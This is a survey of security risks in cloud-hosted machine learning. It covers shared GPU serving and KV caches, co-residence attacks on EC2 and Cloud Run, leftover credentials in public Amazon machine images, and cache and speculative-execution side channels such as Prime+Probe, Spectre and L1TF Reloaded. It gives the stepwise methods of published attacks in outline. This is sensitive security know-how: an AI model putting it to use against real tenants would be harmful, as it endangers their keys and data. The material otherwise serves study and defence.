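# Security of cloud-hosted machine learning: side channels, platform flaws and trust in the provider

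## What a hosted machine learning service is and who must be trusted

A hosted machine learning service trains or runs models for customers on the provider's computers. A customer sends data over the internet and receives a result, such as a trained model or a chatbot's answer. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Inference means using the trained model. Both mostly run on GPUs, chips that perform many multiplications at once, and GPUs are expensive enough that many companies rent them.

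*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) is the US standards agency's account of how such renting works. The provider pools its equipment to serve many customers and reassigns it as demand shifts. A customer, or tenant, generally neither controls nor knows exactly where its work runs. It has to trust a provider whose machines it cannot inspect, and it often shares those machines with other tenants it cannot identify.

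### The layers a customer can rent

At the lowest level of service, which Mell and Grance call infrastructure as a service, a tenant rents raw machines, for example from Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud. The tenant chooses the operating system, installs software and loads its data, while the provider runs the hardware and the software that divides it among tenants.

Cloud providers commonly divide a computer among tenants using virtual machines or containers. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and runs under a supervising program called the hypervisor, which makes it appear to be a private computer. Containers share one operating system, which keeps each container's files and running programs separate from the others'. A container starts faster and uses less memory, but an error in the shared operating system can expose every container on the machine, whereas an attacker inside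 a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor. With either method, tenants share the same memory chips. A tenant can pay for a whole machine so that no one else uses it at the same time, but other tenants still use the same hardware before and after.

Managed platforms for training and deploying models, such as Amazon SageMaker, are one layer up. The tenant supplies training data and some code. The platform starts the machines, runs the job, stores the finished model and gives it a web address where other programs can query it. In Mell and Grance's terms, this is platform as a service, where the tenant controls only its own application and perhaps some settings. To provide this convenience, the provider runs a great deal of software that handles the tenant's data and weights, and all of it has to keep customers apart.

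The top layer is the model API, through which a program sends a prompt and receives an output, usually at a price per token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access this way. Customers pick a model by name and set a few options. They cannot see the weights, the chips or the serving software, so they mostly have to trust that the provider is running the model they chose.

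Other companies rent from one party and sell to another. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, make most of their money by renting out GPUs for AI. Their revenue exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). Model makers are among their biggest customers. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to Gibson's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). Gibson also cites a warning by the research firm GlobalData that neoclouds spend far more cash than they generate, and that those without strong backing will have to merge or find a buyer. Their customers could then depend on a provider they did not choose.

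Model makers also rent computing from cloud providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it has further deals with SpaceX, and its own software spreads work across the suppliers' different chips. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers, which also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business. The warning is about commercial strategy and does not suggest that a supplier has read prompts or copied weights. Still, much of the hardware belongs to companies with which the person typing the prompt has no contract.

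Relays and resellers add more companies between the customer and the provider. A relay such as OpenRouter gives a customer one account, translates each request into the format of whichever provider will serve it, and pays that provider's bill. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenRouter's own figures of more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users. Relays often forward many customers' requests under one credential, so thousands of customers may look like one to the provider. None of the five open-source relay programs that Sun and colleagues ran gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. Even a careful operator would run short of separate credentials on Anthropic's direct API, which keeps stored prompts separate between workspaces but allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces. A relay may also retry a failed request elsewhere or pass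 it to another relay, in which case the user could not list the companies that handled the prompt.

### The path of a prompt

When somebody asks an assistant in an office program to summarise a contract, the application first adds text of its own, such as standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use and the earlier conversation. These additions can be long. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public examples from three coding assistants and found between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens of reproducible text ahead of the user's private request.

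The device encrypts the whole message before sending it, so an internet provider or office network can carry it but not read it. Such an on-path observer can still see which service the message is going to, how large it is and when it was sent. The encryption ends at the service's entry point, and the service provider's software handles readable text from there on. If a relay sits between the device and the service, it decrypts the message and encrypts it again for the next company.

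A gateway receives all customers' requests and routes each one to a server. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov explain in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* that the router at Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts open models, estimates how many tokens each server is already processing and spreads new requests accordingly. A server is rarely a single chip. Kimi K2.5, one of the models Cloudflare hosts, has over a trillion weights, which take up about 560 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100 GPU holds about 80. One copy of the model, which customers share, therefore needs at least eight H100s, not counting the memory needed to store data about prompts.

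Now comes prefill. The model processes the entire input and produces the first token of the answer. For each input token it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which later tokens draw on to work out which earlier words matter to them. The server stores these in the KV cache so that it need not compute them again at every step. The cache amounts to a working copy of the conversation in numerical form, and it is big. *RAPID-Serve* (2026), a paper on scheduling this work, approximates its size for one request as

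KV cache bytes = 2 × L × S × H × D × E

Here L is the number of layers in the model, S the number of tokens so far, H the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) per layer, D the count of numbers in each head's key or value, and E the bytes per number. The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. In a model with 80 layers, 8 heads of 128 numbers each per layer, and 2 bytes per number, each token occupies about 330 kilobytes, so a contract of 10,000 tokens occupies about 3.3 gigabytes.

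With caches of that size, a server does not have enough memory to reserve the maximum for every request. vLLM, a widely used serving program, instead splits the KV cache into fixed-size pages and allocates them as needed. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) traces this technique to the way operating systems manage ordinary memory. With this method, different customers' conversations are stored in the same GPU memory at the same time, on pages that other customers recently used. To save computation, providers also keep some caches and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. This is called prefix caching, and it can let one customer detect what another has sent.

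Many services run prefill and decode on separate machines, which *DualPath* (2026) treats as the de facto standard. The KV cache must then cross the data centre's internal network, which is also shared. For conversations with several turns, the provider often keeps the cache in distributed storage.

Decode produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, and the server does this for a batch of customers at once. Early systems kept a batch together until its longest answer was complete, which left GPUs idle as the shorter ones finished. *SUN* (2026) describes continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch and new ones join at every step.

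Prefill servers also batch their work, and everything in one step starts and finishes together, so a customer's delay depends partly on what other customers have sent. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) divides the time to first token, the delay before the first piece of the answer arrives, into time at the gateway, time in the queue and the duration of the steps in which the prompt runs. Other customers' requests can lengthen all three. On a large service the effect may be too small to notice. Sun and Xiao sent long and short prompts to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs and timed other requests sent just before and after them. Any difference in those timings between long and short prompts was within measurement noise.

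Most services then stream the answer's tokens back to the user, encrypting and sending each piece as soon as the model generates it. An observer on the network path therefore sees packets whose sizes and timing depend on the text.

### Why providers share hardware

Most of the financial benefit comes from processing requests in batches. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory, and for a single request that takes far longer than the arithmetic. Once the GPU has read the weights, it can use them for every request in the batch. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that a single request to the model Kimi K2.6 ran at 125 tokens per second. Sixty-four requests on the same hardware ran at a combined 2,192 tokens per second, producing more than 17 times as much text for the same rent. Each request still received about 34 tokens per second, which is faster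 than people read.

On those figures, a customer who used a private copy of the model and sent it one request at a time would pay about 17 times as much per token. A customer with heavy, steady traffic could fill its own batches and would pay much less extra. Prefill also benefits less from batching requests together, because a single long prompt can already saturate a GPU, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) points out.

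Reusing caches also saves money. Chen and colleagues report that when Cloudflare got its heaviest internal users to label requests from the same session, the share of input tokens it could take from cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%. A defence that gives each tenant its own machine or cache loses some of these savings, as does one that holds fast responses until a slow one would have been ready.

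### What needs protection, and from whom

Prompts and outputs may contain contracts, medical histories or unreleased code. Training data may include records about people who never dealt with the provider. Weights can represent most of what a model maker has spent, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for it. The result may also be incorrect, because a customer who pays for a particular model may get output from a different one, or the model may not be run properly on the customer's input.

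Concern about leaks and wrong results is much older than machine learning. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) observed that a service with no unauthorised access can still harm its customer, either by not performing as advertised or by leaking the customer's input to the service's owner. Lampson noted that wrong outputs at least leave the customer with evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. With language models that evidence is weaker, because a cheaper model served under a more expensive one's name still writes fluent answers, and no single answer proves the substitution.

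The possible adversaries start with different levels of access. Another tenant has an ordinary paid account. Sun and Xiao assume this attacker can choose its own prompts and see its own answers, timings and usage counts, but can't see inside the servers. A hostile API user may have the same kind of account but targets the model itself. An intruder has broken into the platform, perhaps through a software error or a stolen password. The provider's own staff already have access to the platform.

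| Adversary | Prompts and outputs | Training data | Weights | Correctness of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Yes, through shared caches and hardware | Yes, if a platform fault opens storage | In part, through shared hardware | Yes, by disturbing shared memory |
| On-path observer | Topic and length, from encrypted traffic | Little | Little | No, but can block or delay |
| Hostile API user | The application's hidden instructions | Fragments that the model memorised | An imitation, built from many answers | Little |
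| Intruder in the platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider or its staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including model substitution |

An intruder and a dishonest administrator can reach the same things, but the protections against them differ. Good engineering by the provider can keep intruders out. A tenant can guard against the provider itself with contracts, audits and, on some machines, trusted execution environments, which are areas of hardware meant to hide their contents even from the machine's owner.

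### Side channels

Other tenants and on-path observers often have to rely on side channels. A side channel is a measurable by-product of a computation, such as its duration, that reveals data it was not meant to reveal. TechTarget's *What is a side-channel attack?* compares using one to finding out where somebody has driven by taking measurements of the car, rather than following it or using a GPS tracker. The distance on the odometer and the fuel missing from the tank, for instance, rule out most destinations. NIST's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as possible sources, and ties the term to cryptographic systems. In hosted machine learning, the secret is more often a prompt or a model's design.

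A software flaw is an error that a programmer can find and correct, such as a server mixing up two memory pages and sending one customer part of another's answer. A side channel can exist even when every program works as its designers intended. For example, a cache is meant to make some responses faster. To close a side channel that relies on the difference in timing, the provider has to give up some of that speed or hide it.

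Covert channels can exploit the same physical effects, but they need a sender that transmits deliberately. NIST defines a covert channel as one that lets two cooperating entities transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. The sender might be a malicious software library that can read a tenant's data but has no permission to send anything out. In an early example from Lampson's note, one program varies how much it computes and how often it moves data in and out of memory, and a second program running at the same time reads the message from the resulting changes in the computer's performance. The channel is noisy, but with suitable encoding the message gets through as long as the first program has any effect on performance. Security researchers often build a covert channel to measure how much information a shared component can carry. That figure is a poor guide to how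 much a victim program would leak, because the victim does not repeat the information or synchronize with the receiver.

Lampson proposed that the operating system make a program's visible behaviour match what the customer had specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding disk accesses it didn't need. Lampson warned that this might be very inefficient, and that a customer willing to accept some leakage could choose a more efficient alternative, which was to limit how much information the channel can carry.

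## The first security studies of Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud

Lampson's two programs were already running on the same computer, but an attacker in a public cloud first has to get onto the target's computer. Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) opened in 2006. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) showed how an ordinary customer could place a virtual machine on the same computer as a chosen target. Other researchers then examined the ready-made disk images that many EC2 tenants used to start their machines, and found passwords and keys that the publishers had left in them.

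### Finding a target and landing beside it

A customer launching a virtual machine on EC2 chose a zone and a machine type. The American region had five machine types and three zones, each with its own power and networking. An attacker who knew the target's zone and type could request the same ones and avoid searching most of the cloud.

Ristenpart and colleagues found that they could infer a target machine's zone and type from its internal address. Every virtual machine had a public internet address and an internal one for traffic within Amazon's network, and anyone renting a machine on EC2 could use the public address to look up the internal one. The researchers launched 20 machines for each of the 15 combinations of zone and type, and found that the three zones used separate ranges of internal addresses. They shut these machines down and, 39 hours later, launched another 100 in one zone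 from a second account. Fifty-five of them received addresses that the first account's machines had used, and no address went to two different types. The researchers then used records of 4,499 launches to map 869 blocks of 256 adjacent addresses, and could assign a single zone and type to 723 of the blocks.

They also needed a way to tell whether two virtual machines shared a computer. On each EC2 computer, a privileged virtual machine called Dom0 relayed all the tenants' network traffic. Traceroute, a standard tool that lists the stops a packet makes, showed Dom0's address as the last stop before the target. If the attacker's machine had the same Dom0, the two were probably on the same computer. The check took at most two packets, so the target was unlikely to notice it.

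To check whether virtual machines with matching Dom0 addresses shared a computer, the researchers built a covert channel between their own virtual machines. The sender read from random places on the shared hard disk to signal a one and did nothing to signal a zero, while the receiver timed its own reads. They found 31 pairs with matching addresses and sent a five-bit message in each direction. Sixty of the 62 messages arrived intact. The other two each had one wrong bit, but the message in the opposite direction was correct both times, so every pair did share a computer.

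The brute-force way to share a physical computer with a target was to launch many virtual machines as probes and check which other machines were on the same hardware. Over 18 days, 1,785 probes in one zone became co-resident with 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4%. Additional probes soon found fewer new targets because EC2 kept placing them on the same few computers, and all 1,785 ran on just 78.

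That tendency made it much easier to hit a particular target. Two accounts that launched machines at about the same time often got the same computers, so the researchers launched a single victim from one account and, within five minutes, 20 probes from another. A probe ended up on the victim's computer in 12 of 30 attempts, or 40%. At ten cents an hour per machine, an attempt cost about two dollars. In a longer test, the success rate was still about the same two days after the victims had started.

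An attacker still has to know roughly when the victim launches a machine. Ristenpart and colleagues point out that many cloud customers run machines only when they need them, so an attacker could watch for a server to disappear and come back. Many services also add machines automatically when traffic rises, so an attacker can cause a launch by sending them traffic. The researchers tried their method on two companies that offered free demonstrations on EC2. They placed a probe on the same computer as the first company's machine in both attempts, using up to 38 probes at a time. They did the same with the second company's machine once, using 40 probes, but several rounds on another day failed, perhaps because the computer was full.

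### What a neighbour could measure

Once co-resident, the researchers took measurements through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A tenant cannot read another tenant's data there, but it can find out how much of the cache the other has been using:

1. The attacker's program reads a block of its own data, which fills much of the cache.
2. It waits until the hypervisor gives the processor to another virtual machine.
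3. When its turn comes round again, it reads the same block and times how long that takes. If the neighbour was busy, the neighbour's data will have pushed some of the attacker's out of the cache, and the second reading is slower.

On EC2 itself, this was enough to test for co-residence without using the network. The researchers timed the cache while flooding a web server with requests, and again while leaving it alone. The two sets of timings differed clearly for two co-resident pairs and hardly at all for a pair on separate computers. In another experiment, they requested a large page from a neighbouring server 50, 100 or 200 times a minute, and the average timing rose with the rate. A company might be able to estimate a competitor's web traffic this way.

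The keystroke experiment was more alarming, but Ristenpart and colleagues ran it on a similar, otherwise idle computer in their laboratory, not on EC2. They looked for the brief burst of activity when somebody typed a letter into a remote login session. They missed 5% of keystrokes, registered a false one about every three seconds, and could time each keystroke to within about 13 milliseconds. They did not learn which keys were pressed, but other researchers had already used such timings to help recover passwords, and the team judged its own precise enough for that. On EC2 the method would have worked only while attacker and victim were taking turns on the same processor core, which the team estimated happened a quarter of the time.

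The researchers did not recover any passwords or cryptographic keys. They thought key theft was possible in principle but harder than on an ordinary computer, because EC2 moved virtual machines between cores and other tenants added noise. Later attacks on shared caches did recover keys. The researchers took measurements only from their own machines. They did land beside other customers' web servers, but only checked that these were still serving pages. They most firmly established the first step of an attack, getting next to the target, and a 40% success rate for two dollars is a strong result for that step.

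The researchers suggested that Amazon assign internal addresses at random and stop Dom0 from answering traceroutes, but they expected this only to slow an attacker down. Amazon could also wipe caches or add random delays, but it would have to anticipate every side channel. They preferred to let customers pay for computers that hold only their own virtual machines. With well-planned placement, a customer would never waste more than one computer's worth of capacity per machine type. The cost of that unused capacity would be small compared with a large company's bill, but it could be several times what a customer with one small virtual machine pays.

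### Placement after the clouds changed

Amazon removed the simplest co-residence check, and it and other providers adopted virtual private clouds, which give each customer a separate internal network. Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, attribute these changes partly to the 2009 study. An attacker could no longer look up a stranger's internal address, so the 2009 study's map of those addresses was useless. Traffic between customers now took the same route whether or not they shared a computer, so network delays no longer revealed co-residence. Many virtual machines also had no local hard disk for an attacker to monitor.

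Varadarajan and colleagues tested whether two virtual machines shared a computer by using the path between processor and memory. Some memory operations must happen as one indivisible step. If a program performs such an operation on data that straddles two blocks of the cache, the processor may briefly lock the path to memory, and every other program on the computer has to wait to use it. One virtual machine did this repeatedly while another timed its own memory accesses. On the researchers' test computers, those accesses took at least 3.4 times as long as usual when the two virtual machines shared a computer. One run of the test took a tenth of a second.

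This version requires control of both machines, so it suits studying a cloud but not attacking a stranger. To test a stranger's website, the attacker can lock the memory path from a machine that may share the site's hardware while requesting pages over the internet. In a trial on EC2 with three web servers sharing the requests, the average response time rose from 4.66 to 10.6 milliseconds when one of them was co-resident with the attacker. With nine servers, the slowdown was too small to be useful.

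To judge whether a cloud's placement was unsafe, Varadarajan and colleagues compared it with random placement. If v victims occupy v of a data centre's N computers and an attacker launches a machines at random, the chance of landing beside at least one victim is

P = 1 − (1 − v/N)^a

If 20 victim and 20 attacker virtual machines were placed at random on 1,000 computers, the chance that at least one attacker would share a computer with a victim would be 33%. The researchers deliberately chose a low number of computers, because random placement is safer in a larger data centre. On EC2, the two accounts never shared a computer when they launched their machines at the same time, the opposite of what happened in 2009. The attacker's success rate rose to 88% after a five-minute wait and 100% after four hours. A run of this size cost the attacker 52 cents on average. Across EC2, Google's cloud and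 Microsoft's Azure, the cost of a run ranged from 14 cents to about eight dollars.

These percentages are not comparable with the 40% of 2009, because landing beside any one of 20 victims is easier than landing beside a particular one. Each is also based on about nine runs with a single victim account. Still, the new networks had not solved the problem. *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2015) also found a way to become co-resident within Amazon's private clouds. Co-residence was easier still on Heroku, a platform that runs customers' applications in containers. Varadarajan and colleagues scaled up two applications there five minutes apart and got them onto the same computer in six of ten attempts, for free.

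In newer services the customer has even less say. Google Cloud Run starts and stops containers as requests arrive, and the customer does not choose a zone or a type of processor. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, wanted to track thousands of these containers, far too many to test pair by pair. They needed a way to recognise each computer on its own, and found one in a counter that the processor sets to zero when it starts up and then increases at a steady rate. A container could read this counter directly, so it could calculate when the computer had last started:

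start time = current time − counter value / counter frequency

Different computers rarely start at the same moment. Together with the processor model, the start time identified a computer almost perfectly.

Zhao and colleagues could then see which computers Google placed containers on. Each account had a set of preferred computers, and 800 containers of one service fitted on 75 of them. If the attacker's set did not overlap with the victim's, launching more containers did not help. With 4,800 containers, the researchers found no co-residence in four of the six combinations of data centre and victim account they tried. But when they relaunched a busy service within about half an hour, Google spread some of the new containers over additional computers. They exploited this by launching 800 containers of each of six services, six times, ten minutes apart. In three American data centres, their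 containers then shared computers with 61% to 100% of a victim's 100 containers.

Setting up the attack cost between $23 and $27, because Google charges little or nothing for idle containers. In the largest of the three data centres, the attacker's containers were on 904 of at least 1,702 computers at once. The attack takes more skill than the one in 2009 and costs about ten times as much, but it covers a large part of a data centre. However, new accounts may run only a few containers at first, and Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker would need months of regular use to get a higher limit.

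They reported their findings to Google in August 2023. Google classed them as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team. A provider can hide the counter from its customers, but on containers without hardware virtualisation this slows every precise time reading, which matters to databases and financial software. *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach beyond Google with a general method for finding exploitable patterns in how such services place work, such as a preference for computers that already have the necessary software packages. According to *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), cloud companies still doubted that anyone could carry out a complete attack. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues then leaked data between tenants on Cloud Run.

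### Secrets and backdoors in public images

An attacker does not need to share a physical server with the victim if the victim's virtual machine already lets them in. To save customers the work of installing software, Amazon offered a catalogue of machine images, each a copy of a disk with an operating system and programs on it. Some came from Amazon and some from companies, but any customer could publish one, often by configuring a virtual machine and saving its disk. Anyone who started a machine from that image got a copy of everything on the saved disk.

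The publisher of an image can harm its users by leaving in malware, outdated software or a way to log in, and a user can harm the publisher by searching the image for private files.

Between November 2010 and May 2011, Balduzzi, Zaddach and colleagues set out to test the entire catalogue of 8,448 Linux and 1,202 Windows images (*A Security Analysis of Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud Service*, 2012). Their program started a machine from each image, tried to log in with common user names, and listed the machine's network services from outside. It then uploaded 24 tests and ran them on the machine with administrator's rights, looking for known software flaws, malware, hidden programs, forgotten passwords and keys, and records of what the publisher had typed. Testing took an average of 21 minutes for a Linux image and 77 for a Windows image. Many images failed to start or could not be logged in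 to, which left 5,303 that the researchers could analyse in depth.

#### Harm to the user

Most of the software was old. A standard scanner found flaws in its highest severity category in 98% of the 253 Windows images and 58% of the 3,432 Linux ones. The averages were 46 such flaws for Windows and 11 for Linux. A user can fix most of them by installing updates, but has to do so quickly. One Windows machine contained malware during the test, but a fresh copy of the same image was clean a few hours later. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the machine had probably picked up the malware from the internet during the test.

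Only one other image contained malware, a Windows one with a program that could record keystrokes and steal files. The scan found just two infected images out of thousands, but it may have missed others, because the virus scanner recognised only known malware and, on Linux, checked only the main program folders. No virus scanner would flag the two Linux images that sent the machine's activity logs, which only an administrator should be able to read, to a computer outside the user's control.

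Leftover logins were far more common. In 21.8% of images, Balduzzi and colleagues found keys or passwords that would have let someone else log in, mostly with full administrator rights. They thought most publishers had forgotten to remove them. People usually administer Linux machines through Secure Shell (SSH), which lets in anyone whose private key matches a public key listed on the machine. A publisher who leaves their own key in an image can therefore log in to every machine started from it. A leftover password is worse, since any user of the image can copy its scrambled form and try to crack it.

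In *AmazonIA*, a second group (Bugiel, Nürnberger and colleagues, 2011) found an SSH key of this kind in about 30% of 1,100 images, including some from well-known open-source projects and from companies that sell security products. Both groups found the problem much worse in Amazon's eastern US region than in Europe. Half of the 1,100 images came from the US region, which may partly explain the higher overall figure.

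A publisher who wants to use such a key must still find the machines it opens, which was often possible. An SSH server proves its identity with its own key, and a new machine should generate a fresh one. Some images skipped this step, so all machines started from them showed the same key to anyone who connected. Balduzzi and colleagues compared these keys with the ones in the catalogue and traced more than 2,100 running machines to the exact image they had started from. For many more, the versions of the services they ran narrowed down the possible images.

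#### Harm to the publisher

Publishers also exposed their own credentials. Balduzzi and colleagues found 67 Amazon API keys, which anyone could use to start machines at the owner's expense, and 56 private SSH keys, 54 of which had no password. Another 74 logins were in the publishers' command histories.

Bugiel and colleagues examined 1,225 images for about $20, helped by Amazon's free allowance for new customers. They found 20 Amazon keys and estimated that a thief could run up more than $3,000 a day in charges with one of them. At the time, customers could not set a spending limit. The researchers also found logins for seven private collections of source code, most belonging to businesses. Some publishers had turned off remote login to keep their software private, but the researchers could still read an image's disk by attaching it to their own machine.

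Deleting a file before publishing an image often did not remove its contents. Most systems only mark a deleted file's space as free, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Three of the four ways to make an Amazon image copied the disk block by block, including the free space. Balduzzi and colleagues took a random sample of 1,100 Linux images and recovered deleted files from 98% of them. To protect the owners, they recorded only the file types and did not read the contents. The recovered files included 293 Amazon certificates and access keys and 232 private SSH keys. They also recovered 8,996 files from an official image that Amazon had published.

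#### Amazon's response

Amazon held customers responsible for what they put in their images and did not routinely scan the catalogue, but it did act on reports. In April 2011, after learning of an image containing a publisher's key, Amazon told affected customers to consider their machines compromised and shut them down. Bugiel and colleagues thanked its security team for a quick and professional response.

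Balduzzi and colleagues first wrote to Amazon about the leftover logins on 19 May 2011. Amazon confirmed the problem, contacted the images' publishers and issued a warning on 4 June. If it could not reach a publisher, it made the image private. It also wrote a guide to sharing images safely. After hearing about the recoverable deleted files in late June, it checked the images from which the researchers had recovered data and went on to check the rest of the catalogue.

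Bugiel and colleagues wanted Amazon to go further and scan every image regularly. They estimated that an outsider could examine all 9,864 free public Linux images for only about $1,550. They also suggested that Amazon's publishing tool warn people who were about to include a key in an image.

#### Images with misleading names

A customer can also use a stranger's image by accident. In 2025 researchers at the security company Datadog described an attack they called whoAMI, after AMI, Amazon's abbreviation for a machine image. Companies often start machines with scripts that search the catalogue for a name and take the newest match. If the script does not also specify the publisher, an attacker can publish an image with a matching name and a later date. The script then starts the company's next machine from that image, and the attacker's software runs inside the company's account. Specifying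 the publisher prevents this, and Amazon now lets customers restrict an account to images from publishers they have approved.

A company that rents machines to train a model faces risks from both other tenants and the machine image. It cannot rely on the size of the cloud to keep an attacker off the same computer, because placement follows patterns that an attacker can learn and influence. Renting a whole computer keeps other tenants off it but does not remove a key that somebody left in the image. To address that risk, the company has to build its own image or check a public one for logins and old software before putting any data on it. The same caution applies to shared containers and model files.

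## Leaks through shared processors

A tenant on the same computer as a target shares the processor, including its cache, with that target. In 2009, Ristenpart's team used the cache to estimate how busy a neighbour was. Later attackers worked out which instructions a neighbour's program was running and used them to infer a cryptographic key or the design of a model.

### How a cache reveals a neighbour's activity

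Each core (the part of a processor that runs a program) has its own small caches, and all the cores share a larger last-level cache. Caches store data and program instructions in 64-byte blocks. A block's address determines which set, or small group of slots, it can go into. When a set is full, a new block replaces an old one.

Ristenpart's team timed reads across much of the cache at once. The Prime+Probe attack times reads from a single cache set. Suppose a set has 12 slots, a cache read takes 60 processor cycles, and a main memory read takes 250.

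1. The attacker reads 12 blocks of its own data that all belong to the same set. They fill it.
2. The attacker waits while the victim's program runs.
3. The attacker reads the 12 blocks again and times the reads. If the victim has not used the set, they take 12 × 60 = 720 cycles. If the victim has loaded one block into it, one of the attacker's blocks is gone, and the reads take 11 × 60 + 250 = 910 cycles.

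On a 2 GHz processor, the difference is about a tenth of a microsecond. It shows that the victim used something stored in that set, such as the instructions of a particular function. The attacker repeats the cycle to record when the victim ran that function.

Flush+Reload needs memory that the attacker and victim share. Some systems save space by keeping one copy of identical memory pages, for example when two tenants run the same software library. The attacker removes a shared block from the cache with a special instruction, waits, and reads the block again. A fast read means the victim used the block in the meantime. The method is more precise than Prime+Probe because the attacker monitors a single block, whereas many blocks can use the same cache set. Cloud providers have stopped merging tenants' memory pages, which prevents Flush+Reload between tenants but doesn't stop Prime+Probe, which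 needs no shared pages.

### Stealing keys in real clouds

In 2012 Zhang and colleagues used a shared cache to recover a decryption key from a neighbouring virtual machine in their laboratory. In 2015 Inci and colleagues extracted RSA keys, which many web servers use to prove their identity, on Amazon's EC2. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues write in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) that the EC2 attack took a long time and depended on large memory pages and a cache design that Intel has since changed in its server processors. In its description of EC2's security, Amazon dismissed Prime+Probe attacks on the last-level cache as impractical.

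Zhao and colleagues tested that belief on Google Cloud Run, where containers often last only minutes. The most common processor there had 57,344 sets, and an attacker does not know in advance which ones the victim's code will use. For each set it might have to watch, the attacker must find a group of its own addresses that fills the set. Other activity on the machine disturbed this search by accessing each set an average of 11.5 times per millisecond, about 40 times as often as on a quiet laboratory machine. The best existing method would have needed 14.6 hours to find groups for all the sets, but Cloud Run stopped a job after an hour at most.

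The researchers cut this to 2.4 minutes. They first used a core's own smaller cache to discard about 15 of every 16 candidate addresses, then repeatedly halved the list to find the useful ones. They also issued many reads at once, which left less time for other tenants to interfere. An attacker who knows the layout of the victim's software library, as attackers usually do when the software is public, needs to prepare only 896 sets.

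Their victim was a web service that signed messages with an old version of the OpenSSL cryptographic library. For each signature, the service drew a secret random number, the nonce, and processed it one bit at a time in a loop. It accessed the watched set once per round if the bit was one and twice if it was zero. Each round took about 9,700 cycles, so the accesses recurred at a predictable frequency. The researchers looked for that frequency to find the right set amid the noise, and succeeded in 94.1% of attempts, in 6.1 seconds on average.

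In the full attack, Zhao and colleagues picked up a signal from 47 of 52 victims and recorded ten signatures from each. They recovered an average of 68% of the nonce bits (median 81%), and about 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. Known methods can compute the private signing key from partial nonces of several signatures. The attack took 19 seconds on average, not counting the time taken to get onto the victim's computer. It shows that noise from other tenants is not a sufficient defence, but because the signing code was obsolete, it doesn't show that current OpenSSL leaks this way.

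### Reading memory through speculative execution

Prime+Probe shows which parts of memory a program uses, but not what they contain. Attacks on speculative execution can read the contents.

When a program says "if this position is within the list, fetch the entry", the processor may have to wait for the information it needs to check the position. To save time, it guesses the outcome and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but whatever it fetched stays in the cache. In the attack called Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, an attacker exploits this as follows:

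1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid positions, until the processor expects the check to succeed.
2. The attacker supplies a position far outside the list. Before the check is complete, the processor fetches the byte stored there, which might be part of a password. Say its value is 65.
3. Still guessing, the processor uses that value to select an entry in a second list, and so brings entry 65 into the cache.
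4. The processor notices its mistake and discards the results, but entry 65 remains in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the second list's 256 entries. Entry 65 is the fast one, so the secret byte was 65.

Chip makers and cloud providers have added many defences since 2018, but removing the underlying cause of these leaks on older processors is so expensive that providers mostly block known ways of exploiting it. *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could combine two flaws that providers considered harmless on their own.

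The first flaw was L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), which affects older Intel processors. A virtual machine can mark one of its own memory addresses as invalid and so make the processor briefly use data from anywhere in the computer's memory, if that data is in the core's own cache. Providers had responded by emptying that cache at certain points and never letting two tenants use a core at the same time. The second was hypervisor code that performed only the first half of a Spectre attack. It could fetch a secret into the cache but did not use the secret to look up an entry in a second list, which is the step that reveals it.

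In the L1TF Reloaded attack, researchers rented a virtual machine whose two virtual processors ran side by side on one core. One made the hypervisor fetch a chosen piece of memory into the core's cache, and the other read it out using L1TF. The rule against sharing cores between tenants helped the researchers, because the hypervisor always put their two virtual processors on the same core.

On Google's cloud, the researchers read the hypervisor's records to locate the victim's virtual machine, then its web server, and finally the server's private key. They read about one byte per second, and about half of those bytes were wrong, so they kept checking whether each value made sense. Of 28 attempts on mostly idle computers, 25 produced the complete key, in 14.2 hours on average. The first step alone could take from half an hour to three days. With three other virtual machines creating as much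 disturbance as possible, all ten attempts succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average.

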